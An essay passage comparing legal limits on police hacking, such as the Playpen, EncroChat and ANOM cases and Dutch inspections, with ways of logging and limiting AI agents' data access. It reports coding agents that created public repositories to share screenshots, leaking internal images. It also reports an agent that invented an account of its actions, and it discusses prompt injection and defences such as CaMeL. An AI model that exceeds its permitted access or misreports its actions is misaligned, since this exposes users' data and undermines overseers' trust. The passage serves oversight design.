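Even 410 mistakes a year is a lot if some disclose a diagnosis, but many would only withhold something harmless. The assistant's precision was 92.8%. If Wu and colleagues counted a decision to share as the positive result, as seems likely, the user would have kept about 7 of every 100 shared items private.

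A deeper problem is that the participants themselves often allowed too much or too little access. An assistant that perfectly predicts what a careless user would click will repeat the user's mistakes faster, whereas a judge is useful partly because they can refuse what the applicant wants.

Prediction therefore seems best for routine data when a wrong prediction would do little harm. The assistant would then ask the user fewer questions, which, like renewal requests, should be specific. "Open 14 emails from October to find your phone bill, then send the bill to your accountant?" gives the user specific actions to approve or reject. The log should also show whether the user or the assistant made each decision, because a prediction could otherwise be mistaken for consent later.

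### A log entry for an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to send last month's phone bill to an accountant. The agent searches the mailbox, opens 14 messages, including two from a clinic, downloads the bill and emails it. It then reports that it has sent the bill. The four German items translate fairly directly:

| German log item | Entry for the agent | What the chat shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and time | Mail connection with read and send access, 3 November 2026, 09:14:05 to 09:14:41 | The time of the reply |
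| System and lasting changes | Personal mail account and laptop; one email sent, one copy of the bill left in the Downloads folder | The email sent |
| Data collected | Reference numbers of the 14 messages and one attachment | The phone bill |
| Responsible unit | The agent program, its version and the company that runs it | The assistant's name |

The chat is accurate, but it leaves out the clinic's emails and the file on the laptop. A user who relied on the chat alone would have no reason to ask why the agent had opened medical emails. The explanation may be innocent, since the emails might have contained the word "bill".

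A chat can also be wrong, because the model writes it. Muse's first explanation of how it had read a columnist's messages was probably invented. The program that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the log, and the model shouldn't be able to edit it. The model's explanation can go in a separate field, labelled as its own account.

German police can leave the reasons for a search out of the log because the court order and case file contain them, but an agent has no case file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confine it to what that person delegated and contest it afterwards. It finds that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

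To meet that standard, the entry also needs the user's request, the permission the agent relied on and the source of any instruction that changed what the agent did. The four German items wouldn't show, for example, that the accountant's address came from a web page and not from the user's contacts. If the address turned out to belong to a thief, that would be the most important fact in the log.

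The log should also include blocked attempts. If an agent looking for a phone bill tries to open a banking app and the program blocks it, the attempt may be the first sign of prompt injection, even though it has done no harm yet.

Few users will read such entries every evening. A short summary could highlight any access that the user's request doesn't explain, such as to the two messages from the clinic. Users could consult the full log if something goes wrong.

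### The cost of keeping records

Because an agent's log describes its user's private life, it is worth stealing, and a log made of screenshots would be worse than a list of actions. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that AI coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub. Glow's *PixelLeak* explains how it happened:

1. A developer asked an agent to change something visible in a program and show colleagues the result.
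2. The agent took screenshots from before and after the change.
3. GitHub lets people attach images to a private project through its website, but the agent worked through text commands, which didn't offer this.
4. The agent put the images in a public repository, where the reviewers could see them and so could everyone else.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reasoned that reviewers wouldn't be able to see images stored in the private project, so it created a public project, which let it do what the developer had asked. At one software vendor, over a dozen agents made the workaround a standard procedure within a week and uploaded more than a thousand images and recordings.

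Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, also reported that the leaked images included customers' billing records. The companies had trouble noticing the leaks because, in 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the accounts that a company would normally check. Security scanners also tend to scan text and miss the contents of images.

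These agents took the screenshots to show their work, but a security log made of screenshots would hold the same sort of material in much larger amounts. An agent that does 20 tasks a day and takes 15 screenshots for each would produce 109,500 a year for one user, more than eight times as many images as Glow found.

The leak is also a reason to keep a log. Creating a public repository is a lasting change, so the second German item covers it. A one-line text entry recording the change could have alerted a company on the first day, without any screenshots.

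Records of approvals can leak too. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that when developers chose "allow always" for a command, Claude Code saved the command in a hidden file on their computer, including any password or access key in it. Developers who later published the project without excluding that file also published those passwords and keys.

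A log should therefore contain references and hashes, but not passwords or the text of messages. If someone deletes the original, however, the log might prove that the agent opened message 4471 when nobody can tell what was in it. The program could keep a screenshot for the few actions that people are likely to dispute, such as payments and sent messages. It could encrypt the screenshots on the user's own device and delete them after a month or two unless the user complains.

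A log reveals private information even if it leaves out what messages say. For example, a spouse who sees that the user sent 30 messages to a divorce lawyer can guess that the user is considering divorce. The log therefore needs protection from people in the same house as well as from hackers.

### WhatsApp's evidence against NSO

A record is little help if its owner won't show it to anyone. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. In 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to stop attacking people through WhatsApp and left it owing $4.4 million. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked her to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the order.

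Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that the evidence came entirely from one witness, a security engineer at WhatsApp's owner, Meta. He said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that matched earlier NSO testing. The signs included how the accounts were registered, device information, and connections to computers that NSO was known to control. WhatsApp withheld the details of how he had found the accounts because it feared that spyware makers would learn to avoid detection.

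On 16 October 2026, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence and hadn't provided the clear and convincing proof she needed. She did not rule that NSO had obeyed the order.

Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now told Smalley that revealing such methods would help NSO, foreign intelligence services and criminals, and that requiring their disclosure would give the spyware industry complete impunity. Her worry is reasonable, since Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. But if a court accepted an engineer's conclusion without the details behind it, the accused company would have no real way to challenge a mistake.

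A company can avoid some of this conflict by logging what an agent did separately from how the company detects attacks. A user who says an agent read a medical letter needs the time, the letter's reference number and the permission the agent used. None of this reveals how the company recognises prompt injection. If Sentinel blocked an action, Meta could disclose the block and keep the detection rule secret.

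The user should also have a copy of the log that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. In a dispute, the company may withhold its records for an honest security reason or because they are embarrassing, and the user can't tell which. An ordinary civil claim in the United States requires less proof than contempt does, since the user only has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Even that is hard if the only evidence is a chat in which the agent reports that it has sent the phone bill.

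## Admissibility: what happens to results obtained outside the limits

A log might show that the police copied a suspect's photos when their warrant covered only messages. A court then has to decide whether prosecutors may use the photos at trial or whether to exclude them, which means refusing to consider them because of how the police obtained them. The photos may be genuine and may prove the crime, so excluding them can let a guilty person go free.

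### Why courts exclude evidence

One reason to exclude the results of an unlawful search is to deter the police, who have less to gain from such a search if they can't use what they find. American courts rely mainly on this reason. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court limited exclusion to police conduct that is deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and bad enough to justify losing the evidence.

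Courts also exclude evidence to protect the person the police searched. A prosecutor who reads a suspect's diary aloud in court adds to the intrusion that began when the police copied it, even if they copied it by honest mistake. Another reason to exclude evidence is to keep the trial fair. A defendant who can't find out how the police obtained a message may be unable to show that it is incomplete or that someone else wrote it.

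The reasons for excluding evidence can lead to different results. Suppose officers hack a phone under a warrant that, unknown to them, the judge had no power to issue, and they later give the defence full details of their software. Exclusion would deter nobody and the trial would be fair, so the only reason to exclude the evidence is to protect the suspect's rights. If the warrant is valid but the police keep their software secret, the main concern is whether the trial is fair.

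An unlawful search often leads to other evidence. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officials illegally took a company's papers and copied them. A court made them return the originals, so they used what they had learned to demand the same papers by subpoena. The Supreme Court refused to allow this, because the officials would still have benefited from the illegal search. American lawyers call evidence derived from an illegal search "fruit of the poisonous tree".

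American courts admit evidence derived from an illegal search if the police also got it from an independent, lawful source, if they would inevitably have found it lawfully, or if its connection to the illegal search is weak enough. For example, if spyware unlawfully revealed where a suspect hid a gun, a court could admit the gun if a search team was about to reach the same spot anyway. German courts have no general rule against derived evidence and mostly decide case by case.

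### The Playpen warrant

Playpen was a website where people shared child sexual abuse material. It ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, wrote in *United States v. Levin* (2017) that the site attracted more than 150,000 users between August 2014 and February 2015. In February 2015, the FBI seized the server and kept the site running from Virginia for about two weeks.

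A federal magistrate judge in Virginia gave the FBI a warrant to use hacking software. When someone logged in to Playpen, the software made their computer reveal its real internet address. Agents used the address to get a name from the internet provider, then obtained a second warrant to search the person's home. Much of the evidence at trial therefore depended on the first warrant.

The computers were all over the country, so the warrant broke the rule about judges' districts that had helped defeat the FBI's 2013 application in Houston. The Eighth Circuit, which ruled on two of the cases in 2017, said that the single warrant implicated more than a hundred defendants and that more than 40 district courts held hearings on whether to exclude the evidence.

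Some trial judges excluded the evidence, but appeals courts reversed them. In *United States v. Werdene* (2018), a typical case, the Third Circuit found that the warrant was void from the start and that the search violated the Fourth Amendment. It still admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when officers reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. A neutral judge had found probable cause, the warrant described its targets specifically, and nothing suggested that the FBI had gone beyond it.

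In *United States v. Henderson*, the Ninth Circuit called the mistake a "fundamental, constitutional error" and reached the same result. The Fifth Circuit gave the clearest explanation in 2019, in a passage reproduced in the legal blog post *CA5, 1 & 10*. Exclusion is about officers' behaviour, so it makes no difference whether a warrant was void from the start or became invalid later.

The article *Relying on Good Faith* argues that the appeals courts were wrong because the Justice Department knew that the warrant broke the rule. The department had asked for a change to the rule in 2013, after the refusal in Houston. That request is good evidence that its lawyers saw a problem, but weaker evidence of bad faith, because the law on such software was unsettled and the agents did ask a judge. Excluding the evidence would also have deterred little once the amended rule allowed such warrants in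 December 2016.

Secrecy caused the FBI more trouble than the invalid warrant did. In the case of Jay Michaud, a Playpen defendant who worked for a school in Washington state, Judge Robert Bryan refused to exclude the evidence over the invalid warrant. But Michaud's lawyers also wanted the full code, including the part that broke into his computer, to check whether the software had done more than the warrant allowed or had left the computer open to someone else.

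The government offered only part of the code. In May 2016, Bryan excluded the evidence that came from the software, and in March 2017 prosecutors dropped the case to avoid disclosing the rest of the code. They kept the option of charging Michaud again if they could release it later. The officers' good faith did not solve this problem, because Michaud still needed the code to defend himself.

### EncroChat and the chance to comment

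EncroChat sold encrypted phones popular with drug dealers. In 2020, French and Dutch police hacked the network and collected messages from tens of thousands of phones, including those of 4,600 users in Germany, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*. France kept the method secret on national defence grounds. Lassalle and Lannier (2026), in *EncroChat*, report criticism that defendants couldn't see the raw files and had to rely on transcripts selected by investigators.

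German prosecutors obtained the messages through a European Investigation Order, the procedure by which one EU country requests evidence from another. The Berlin Regional Court doubted that this was lawful and sent questions to the EU's highest court. The ruling, which the Court of Justice of the EU's *EncroChat* (2024) summarises, allowed prosecutors to request existing data without a judge's approval. But it required criminal courts to disregard evidence when two conditions are both met:

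1. The defendant isn't in a position to comment on the evidence.
2. The evidence is likely to have "a preponderant influence on the findings of fact".

Secret evidence that only confirms other proof may stay in the case, as may decisive evidence that the defendant can challenge. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case*, a party must be able to comment "effectively" on the evidence. This word matters because a defendant can always say that a message is fake but may need technical data to show it. The EU court left national courts to decide how much data is enough.

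In December 2024, the Berlin court acquitted a wine-bar owner of most of the drug charges against him because it considered the EncroChat messages inadmissible. It found that the police had taken them from phones in Germany, not from a server in France. Prosecutors therefore needed a German court's approval, and no German court would have given it, because owning an EncroChat phone wasn't enough reason to suspect someone of a crime. France also hadn't notified Germany properly, and nobody had told the court how the police had intercepted the data. The same court had excluded EncroChat messages in July 2021, but a higher Berlin court overturned that decision within two months.

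A year later, on 17 December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) set aside the acquittal and ordered a new trial. The man had admitted at a detention hearing that he wrote the messages, and two convicted dealers had confessed to selling him drugs by the kilogram. The BGH held that the Berlin court had dismissed these statements without good reason, and that they might be enough to convict him even if the messages were inadmissible. It didn't rule directly on whether the messages had to be excluded.

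The BGH also told the new trial court to follow the BGH's earlier rulings on EncroChat, which it saw no reason to change. The Berlin judges had given the messages less weight because the method was secret, but the BGH wanted concrete signs that someone had manipulated the messages. In May 2026, the BGH dismissed another Berlin defendant's appeal against the use of EncroChat data.

The BGH's demand for concrete signs is reasonable when a defendant has admitted writing the messages, but when a defendant denies writing them, it comes close to requiring proof from files that only the police have.

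Courts elsewhere have disagreed about similar evidence. In 2026, a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded chats from SkyECC, another encrypted phone network that police infiltrated. The Joint Defense Team, a group of defence lawyers, says in *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026) that the court did so because the defendants couldn't challenge the collection and transfer of the chats in either Italy or France. In October, Austria's Constitutional Court held in VfGH's *Ausland Chats Beweismittel* that criminal courts may use chats that foreign authorities have decrypted. A defence lawyer argues in a press release, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), that under the ruling courts must still exclude such chats if the foreign authorities violated defendants' fundamental rights.

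### Why Germany allowed the ANOM chats

In the ANOM operation, the FBI collected messages without having to hack anyone's phone. It recruited a developer of encrypted phones, who sold a new model called ANOM through his contacts in organised crime. Each phone secretly sent a copy of every message to a server in an EU country that the FBI has promised not to name. That country passed the copies to the United States under court orders that remain secret, and the FBI later gave German authorities the chats connected to Germany.

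A court in Mannheim sentenced an ANOM user to six and a half years in prison for drug dealing, based almost entirely on his chats. He complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). In *Keine verfassungsrechtlichen Bedenken gegen die Verwertbarkeit von ANOM-Chatdaten als Beweismittel* (2025), its decision of 23 September, the BVerfG rejected the complaint as inadequately argued, but also explained why it had no constitutional objection to the evidence.

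In German law, excluding evidence is an exception that needs special justification, because it makes the truth harder to establish. Judges weigh the rule that the authorities broke, and how seriously they broke it, against the interest in solving the crime. The constitution can require exclusion if the defendant has too little influence on the trial, if reliable fact-finding becomes impossible, or if using the evidence would intrude disproportionately on the defendant's personality rights. It can also require exclusion if the authorities deliberately or systematically ignored safeguards, because courts must not reward them for it, which is close to a deterrence rationale.

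The BVerfG found that none of this applied. German courts don't normally check whether a foreign country followed its own law, so the secret court orders made no difference. They presume that the foreign country respected basic rights unless facts suggest otherwise. The surveillance was limited to ANOM users, and the conditions for a German wiretap would have been met. The defendant could comment on the chats and dispute their authenticity, which he conspicuously hadn't done.

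This last reason is persuasive for this defendant, but less so as a general rule. According to *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?*, the United States had said it would not provide witnesses or authenticate documents for German trials. A defendant who believed that someone had altered a chat would have had little to examine. The article also warns that when one country collects evidence and another uses it, defendants may be unable to assert their rights in either. The presumption that the foreign country behaved properly is very hard to rebut when the relevant facts are secret.

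### Discarding what an agent shouldn't have read

For an agent, the closest equivalent to a judge excluding evidence is to stop the agent from using material it obtained outside its limits. Suppose a user lets an agent read their calendar and airline emails to plan a work trip, and the agent also opens a letter from a clinic. The program that runs the agent could remove the letter from the agent's memory and block any result based on it.

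Restoring an agent to an earlier state could work better than excluding evidence in one respect. A detective can't forget an unlawfully copied letter, but a program can save the agent's state before each step and return to the last version from before the agent opened such a letter. The program can't take back an email the agent has already sent, so it should check for out-of-scope access before anything leaves the device.

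There is also little need for a good-faith exception for agents. American courts admit evidence that police obtained through an honest mistake because excluding it might free a criminal. Discarding a clinic letter that an agent obtained outside its limits carries no such risk, so the program should discard it whether the agent made a mistake or followed a stranger's hidden instructions.

The main objection to discarding results is that it can hurt the user the limit is meant to protect. If the letter gives the date of an operation that clashes with the trip, the user would want the agent to take that into account. The program could report that the agent opened the letter without permission and ask the user whether to use it. But developers could abuse this by letting agents read too much and then offering users the better result.

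### Tracking what depends on the letter

By the time the program detects the problem, the agent may have used the letter in other work. Dependency tracking records which items went into each new one, so that the program can find everything derived from the letter:

1. The program labels each item the agent reads with its source and whether the permission covers it.
2. Whenever the agent produces something new, the program gives it the labels of everything that went into it.
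3. When the program discovers that the letter was out of scope, it finds every item with the letter's label.
4. It discards those items and has the agent redo the necessary ones without the letter.
5. If one of them has already left the device, it tells the user, who may be able to correct it.

For the work trip, the records might look like this:

| Item | Made from | Depends on the letter? | What the program does |
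|---|---|---|---|
| Free dates, 9–13 March | Calendar | No | Keeps it |
| List of fares | Airline emails | No | Keeps it |
| Note to avoid 12 March | Clinic letter | Yes | Discards it |
| Proposed trip, 9–11 March | Free dates and note | Yes | Redoes it from the free dates |
| Draft booking | Proposed trip and fares | Yes | Redoes it from the new proposal |

If the calendar also showed an appointment on 12 March, the agent could propose the same dates again without relying on the letter. The calendar would be an independent source, much like the lawful independent source that can make derived evidence admissible in an American court.

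Labelling new items correctly is the hard part. A model reads its whole context, so anything it writes after opening the letter might depend on the letter, including the list of fares. If the agent opened the letter at step 3 of 20, a cautious program would have to flag everything from the next 17 steps. Asking the model what it used wouldn't solve this, because its answer may be wrong.

Information-flow control tracks labels on data and blocks uses that break a rule. Most research on it aims to stop prompt injection, but the same labels could also be used to identify results obtained outside the agent's limits, so that they can be discarded.

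*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that avoids the shared context. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use any tools, extracts details such as dates from emails and files. Ordinary software runs the program, records which data each value came from, and checks the rules before the agent acts. The fares would not carry the letter's label because the program never combined them with the letter.

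CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with provable security. An unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL typically needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, so a task that would otherwise cost 10 cents might cost 27 or 28.

A result can also depend on the letter without containing anything from it, as when the agent books a flight only because the letter doesn't mention an operation. CaMeL has a stricter mode that counts such dependencies, but it flags more results and so would discard more useful work.

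Other designs keep the usual agent loop. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues put sensitive results in sealed variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. The label spreads to the model's later work only if the model opens a variable. RTBAS, a system by Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), instead estimates which parts of the context influenced the next action. On AgentDojo, it stopped all the targeted attacks and lost only 2% of task performance under attack. This approach is much less demanding than rewriting every task as a program, but an estimate can miss a dependency, so it gives weaker grounds for telling a user that a result is clean.

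### Deleting data with proof

Even if the agent redoes its work, copies of the letter may remain in its long-term memory, in backups or on the company's servers. The company can say it has deleted them, but the user can't easily check, because proving that no copy exists is much harder than proving that one does.

Cryptographic erasure makes deletion partly provable. The program encrypts all the data from a task with a key used only for that task. When the data must be deleted, the program destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. A secure chip can hold the key and sign a statement that the key has been destroyed. This doesn't account for copies made while the data was readable, so the company also has to show who could read it during the task. The user should also be able to keep a copy, because immediate deletion could destroy the evidence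 for a complaint.

Deletion is most difficult after training. If the company has trained a model on the letter, it could retrain the model without the letter, but this may be extremely expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the letter's influence more cheaply, but it is hard to verify that nothing remains.

A regulator can also order a company to delete the whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. This is close to excluding derived evidence, because the company lost what it had built from the data as well as the data itself. But a regulator would probably hesitate to make a company delete a general-purpose model with millions of users over a few clinic letters, much as the appeals courts hesitated to exclude the Playpen evidence.

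### Who would enforce the rule

The program that runs the agent can discard results automatically, but the company that wants those results may have written the program. A business that buys agents for its staff could require dependency tracking in its contract and test the tracking by placing a distinctive false detail in a file the agent is not permitted to access. If the detail affects the agent's work, the tracking has failed. Data-protection authorities in the EU can order companies to erase personal data, and for serious violations can fine them up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

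Enforcement also depends on who has to prove what. In the ANOM case, secrecy worked against the defendant, because the court presumed the foreign authorities had behaved properly. In Michaud's case, the government had to choose between disclosing its code and losing the evidence. The second approach suits agents better, because the company controls the records. If it can't show that a result didn't depend on out-of-scope data, it should have to treat the result as derived from that data. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by keeping poor records.

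Discarding results that an agent obtained outside its limits would do little by itself to change developers' incentives. Police want convictions, and they can lose a case if evidence is excluded. A developer, by contrast, may hardly notice when one of the agent's travel plans is discarded, and the annoyed user may blame the privacy limit.

Discarding results obtained outside the limits removes the benefit only when someone detects the violation. Suppose each out-of-scope reading is worth €1 to a developer, and the program detects 20% of them. If the developer loses only that €1 when caught, it still gains an average of 80 cents per reading. A fine would have to exceed €4 per detected reading to make the practice unprofitable. With 95% detection, the average gain falls to 5 cents, and a fine of about 6 cents would be enough.

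## How well the legal limits have worked in practice

Years of court cases about the limits on police hacking don't show whether those limits are effective. A court usually decides what a rule means, whether it is valid, or whether the police broke it in one case. It rarely learns what the police's software does on everyone else's phones. A rule is effective if it changes what happens on devices, for example because the police copy fewer photos, use a different tool or stop earlier than they otherwise would.

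A rule may be litigated and still have no effect. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered the country's technical limit on source interception more than once without deciding whether any tool can meet it. A rule can also work well without reaching a court. For example, if an officer promptly deletes a suspect's emails to a lawyer, nobody has a reason to sue.

We can only tell whether a rule works by checking what the police did. Some of the best public evidence comes from the Netherlands, where police have been allowed to hack suspects' devices since March 2019.

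### The Dutch inspections

One specialist team, DIGIT, does the hacking for the Dutch police, and the country's justice inspectorate reports on it every year. The inspectorate's fourth report, *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2022*, covers 31 cases, up from eight in 2019. The inspectorate concluded that after four years the police still weren't following several of the rules properly.

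| Rule or ministerial promise | What inspectors found for 2022 |
|---|---|
| Officers stay within the order | They did in the great majority of cases |
| A testing service normally approves a tool before use | Orders allowed a tool without prior approval in 26 of the 31 cases |
| The vendor can't reach the data or take over the phone | A contract restricts the vendor's access, but the police can't enforce or check this technically |
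| Logs reveal irregularities during and after a hack | The police had many logs but checked them only ad hoc |
| The police destroy privileged material, such as messages to a lawyer | DIGIT kept it, because prosecutors thought another rule forbade altering recorded data |

DIGIT mostly logged whatever its software recorded by default and hadn't worked out what a reviewer would need. It relied heavily on recordings of officers' screens and keystrokes, some of which were missing in early 2022, partly because of technical faults. A new recording system closed the gaps, but it produced so much footage that reviewers could hardly use it to find a problem unless they already knew where to look.

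Officers also kept a written journal, which was sometimes wrong or incomplete. Some official reports based on it left out officers who, according to the system logs, had taken part in the hack. To protect police methods, prosecutors had told the team to put as little as possible in the official reports and as much as possible in the journal. A court could therefore find it hard to notice an error in the journal.

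The finding that officers mostly stayed within their orders is good evidence about their conduct but weaker evidence about what the software did, because the inspectors couldn't see how the commercial tools worked.

Because the inspectorate had reported the same problems year after year, it then stopped checking individual hacks against the rules and began to monitor DIGIT's efforts to build its own quality control system. Inspectie JenV's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2024* (2025) says that inspectors examined no individual cases that year. Staff still found mistakes mainly by being alert, and they didn't fully know the legal rules. The inspectorate expected a first working version of the system by the end of 2025. It warned that until then there might be limited internal checks and no outside supervision of individual cases.

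A company that runs agents could easily repeat the mistake with its logs, because recording everything is easier than deciding what would count as a violation. An agent's log should let a program flag likely violations, such as the agent opening files outside the folder named in the task.

### What official figures leave out

German statistics show how many investigations had a court order for hacking and how many led to a hack. Nationally, about a third of the source interceptions ordered in 2024 never took place. The newest state figures vary widely. Lower Saxony carried out only two of nine source interceptions in 2025 (Landtag Niedersachsen, *Jahresübersicht zu Maßnahmen nach § 100a StPO 2025*, 2026), while Rhineland-Palatinate carried out all nine of its interceptions in 2024 (Rheinland-Pfalz, *Jahresübersicht zu Maßnahmen nach § 100a StPO*).

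In both states, courts ordered source interception in about 3% of the investigations that involved telecommunications surveillance. The police use it sparingly, perhaps because the law restricts them or because the phones are too hard to hack. The figures don't show the reason, how many requests judges refused, what the software collected, or whether it could have collected more.

The United States publishes even less. TechRepublic's *FBI Pegasus Records Expose a Blind Spot in US Spyware Oversight* (2026) reports that the federal courts will separately count wiretaps that use spyware or other hacking, starting with those in 2028, with the first figures due in 2029. The figures will cover only the interception of live communications. A hack that copies stored files may never appear, because it can count as a search instead of a wiretap, and the courts' annual report also excludes foreign-intelligence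 interceptions. The Playpen operation probably wouldn't have counted either, because its software collected internet addresses, not conversations.

The figures also don't cover how close an agency came to using a tool. In May 2021, an FBI document proposed guidelines for using Pegasus in criminal investigations and mentioned specific cases where it might help. That July, the FBI told its staff to stop this work. The records don't establish that it ever used Pegasus in an investigation.

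Agents are much easier to study because people use them so often. If one operation in 100 broke the limits, inspectors who checked 31 operations without error would still have a 73% chance of finding no violation. At the same rate, a business whose staff give agents 10,000 tasks a month would expect about 100 violations, enough to see whether a new limit reduces them. But it would have to count the violations. An agent company that published only the number of tasks completed would leave the same gap as the German figures.

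### Tools that do more than the order allows

In early 2022, newspapers reported that Israeli police had misused spyware. A team led by Amit Merari, a deputy attorney general, investigated and reported that August that it had found no sign that the police had hacked phones without a court order. But their tool had collected kinds of data that a wiretap order doesn't allow. The prosecutors' later review, which exposed the unlawful copying in the murder case, found that police had collected more data than allowed in other cases too.

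Both reviews came from inside the Israeli state's legal service, and they don't give a reliable rate for all police hacking. But they show that a tool can exceed the terms of a genuine court order.

Extra functions can also become lawful after the police start using them. According to Italy's reply for the Venice Commission's report on spyware, the country's code of criminal procedure expressly allows spyware only for recording face-to-face conversations through a portable device. Italy's Court of Cassation has nevertheless accepted a screenshot of a spreadsheet open on a suspect's computer, and the use of a keylogger, which records what someone types, to get a suspect's email password.

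A tool can also mislead investigators by collecting too little. Dutch police once hacked a terrorism suspect's messages and saw parts of a conversation that seemed to incriminate him. They didn't see the whole conversation, in which he explicitly rejected terrorist ideas, until much later, when he was already in custody.

Excess collection will recur with agents, probably more often, because their permissions are often broad. It is also easier to detect, because a business can place a file that no task requires on a test computer and count how often the agent opens it. The police can't run such a test on a suspect's phone, although they could on a phone of their own.

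### Software that buyers can't inspect

The Dutch police used commercial software in 25 of the 31 cases in 2022. The inspectorate called it a "black box" because neither the police nor the inspectors knew exactly how it worked. The vendor could work on the software while the police were using it on a suspect's phone, and could technically access what it collected. The police couldn't rule out that hacked phones were connected to the vendor's server, though a minister had promised parliament that this wouldn't happen.

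The law allowed the police to skip testing a tool in exceptional cases, if the tool's nature made testing unsuitable. Prosecutors decided that this applied to the commercial phone software, so the exception became standard practice. The police submitted only three tools for testing in 2022. All three passed, but the testing service had one employee available for the work.

The government now plans to change the rule. In a letter to parliament in May, the Dutch Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) said that the police will have to submit every tool for testing but may use one that doesn't fully pass. Prosecutors will then decide whether the results need further checks. Testing every tool should tell courts more about a tool's weaknesses than skipping the test does. The police will also no longer have to find a tool that meets the standard.

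Someone who uses an agent on its maker's cloud computer is in much the same position as the Dutch police. The company may promise that its staff don't read the user's files, but the user can't check whether that's true. An agent on the user's own Mac is easier to check, because Apple's operating system can record which files the agent opens, independently of its maker. Large customers can also demand an independent inspection before they buy, but one inspection wouldn't be enough because the company may update the agent later.

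### Cases that courts don't see

Secrecy protects police methods, but it also hides mistakes from the people who might complain about them. *Evaluatie Wet Computercriminaliteit III* (van Uden, Nijhuis and van der Meer, 2025), a study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, covers police hacking from April 2021 to April 2024. Judges allowed police to hack 125 devices in 89 investigations. Prosecutors answered a survey about 65 cases, of which trial judges had considered only 20 on the merits.

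The researchers knew of just three cases in which the defence had challenged the hacking. In one, the court agreed that the file lacked required information about an unapproved tool, but this had no consequences for the prosecution.

Prosecutors gave several reasons why challenges are rare. The police often seize the hacked phone when they arrest the suspect and find the same messages on it, so the prosecution doesn't need the copies obtained by hacking. Case files may also mention the hack only briefly. A defence lawyer said that Dutch courts now hardly ever exclude evidence, so seeking a lower sentence can be more useful. These explanations come mostly from prosecutors, because the researchers managed to interview hardly any defence lawyers with experience of such cases.

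The minister disputes the conclusion that courts seldom check the tools. According to the letter, the official report always mentions the use of a tool, and a judge may consider it without mentioning it in the judgment. That is true, but the letter gives no figure for how often judges do so. The government should find out, because the new testing rule relies on judges to weigh the results.

Unlike a suspect under surveillance, an agent's user knows about the agent and can complain. But few people will sue because an assistant opened the wrong email, and many companies' terms send disputes to private arbitration. The people who wrote to the user are nearly as uninformed as the suspect. Courts are therefore unlikely to see most violations by agents either, so a lack of court cases would be poor evidence that the limits are working.

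### Judges who rarely refuse

Where figures exist, judges approve nearly all the surveillance requests they receive. In 2015, American judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps, and the federal courts' annual report recorded no refusals. Judges may not be examining the requests closely, or prosecutors may be dropping weak ones before a judge sees them. In the Netherlands, an internal committee of the prosecution service reviews each proposed hack before a judge does, and one prosecutor told van Uden and colleagues that the committee's review was stricter than the judge's.

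An approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The refusals in Houston and Akron show that a judge can stop a request that is too broad, but they don't show how many similar requests other judges have granted.

Agents' users are likely to approve requests even more readily. But a business, unlike a court, can measure how carefully its staff decide. It could occasionally insert a harmless test request that they should refuse, such as a request to open payroll files to book a restaurant. If most of them approve it, the approval step provides little protection.

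### How other countries compare

Replies collected by the Venice Commission suggest that detailed limits on spyware are far from universal. Bosnia and Herzegovina reported that it had no special legal framework for spyware, and Poland reported that its law didn't clearly list the data spyware may collect. Greece hadn't issued the decree that was supposed to regulate spyware. Ireland's law on surveillance devices excludes interception, so any state spyware used under it would have to avoid calls and texts, whereas German source interception targets communications.

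Most of the replies describe the law rather than what the police do. The Dutch reply is unusual because it cites a study of actual use, covering 26 investigations in the first two years. The Netherlands looks worse than many countries partly because it has published its failures. A country with no inspections may have the same problems or much bigger ones. Likewise, an agent company that reports hundreds of violations may be safer than one that reports none.

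### Limits that changed what police did

Some limits have clearly worked. Austria's police never used their 2018 hacking power because the Constitutional Court struck it down first. A total ban like this is the easiest kind of limit to verify.

Some evidence also suggests that the law can change a tool. In September 2021, German media reported that the Federal Criminal Police Office had bought a version of Pegasus with some functions disabled, because the full version would have broken German law. If the reports are right, the vendor could supply a narrower product when a customer needed one. No public test has shown whether the disabled functions stayed disabled.

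Dutch officers have corrected their own mistakes. In 2022, they departed from an order in a way that might have been unlawful, but they noticed in time, deleted the data and didn't pass it to the investigators. In 2024, they told the inspectorate that they had entered a device the order didn't cover. They had found the mistake quickly because of how they had prepared the operation. These examples depend partly on the police noticing and reporting their own errors, but they suggest that a specific order helps, because officers can check their actions against it.

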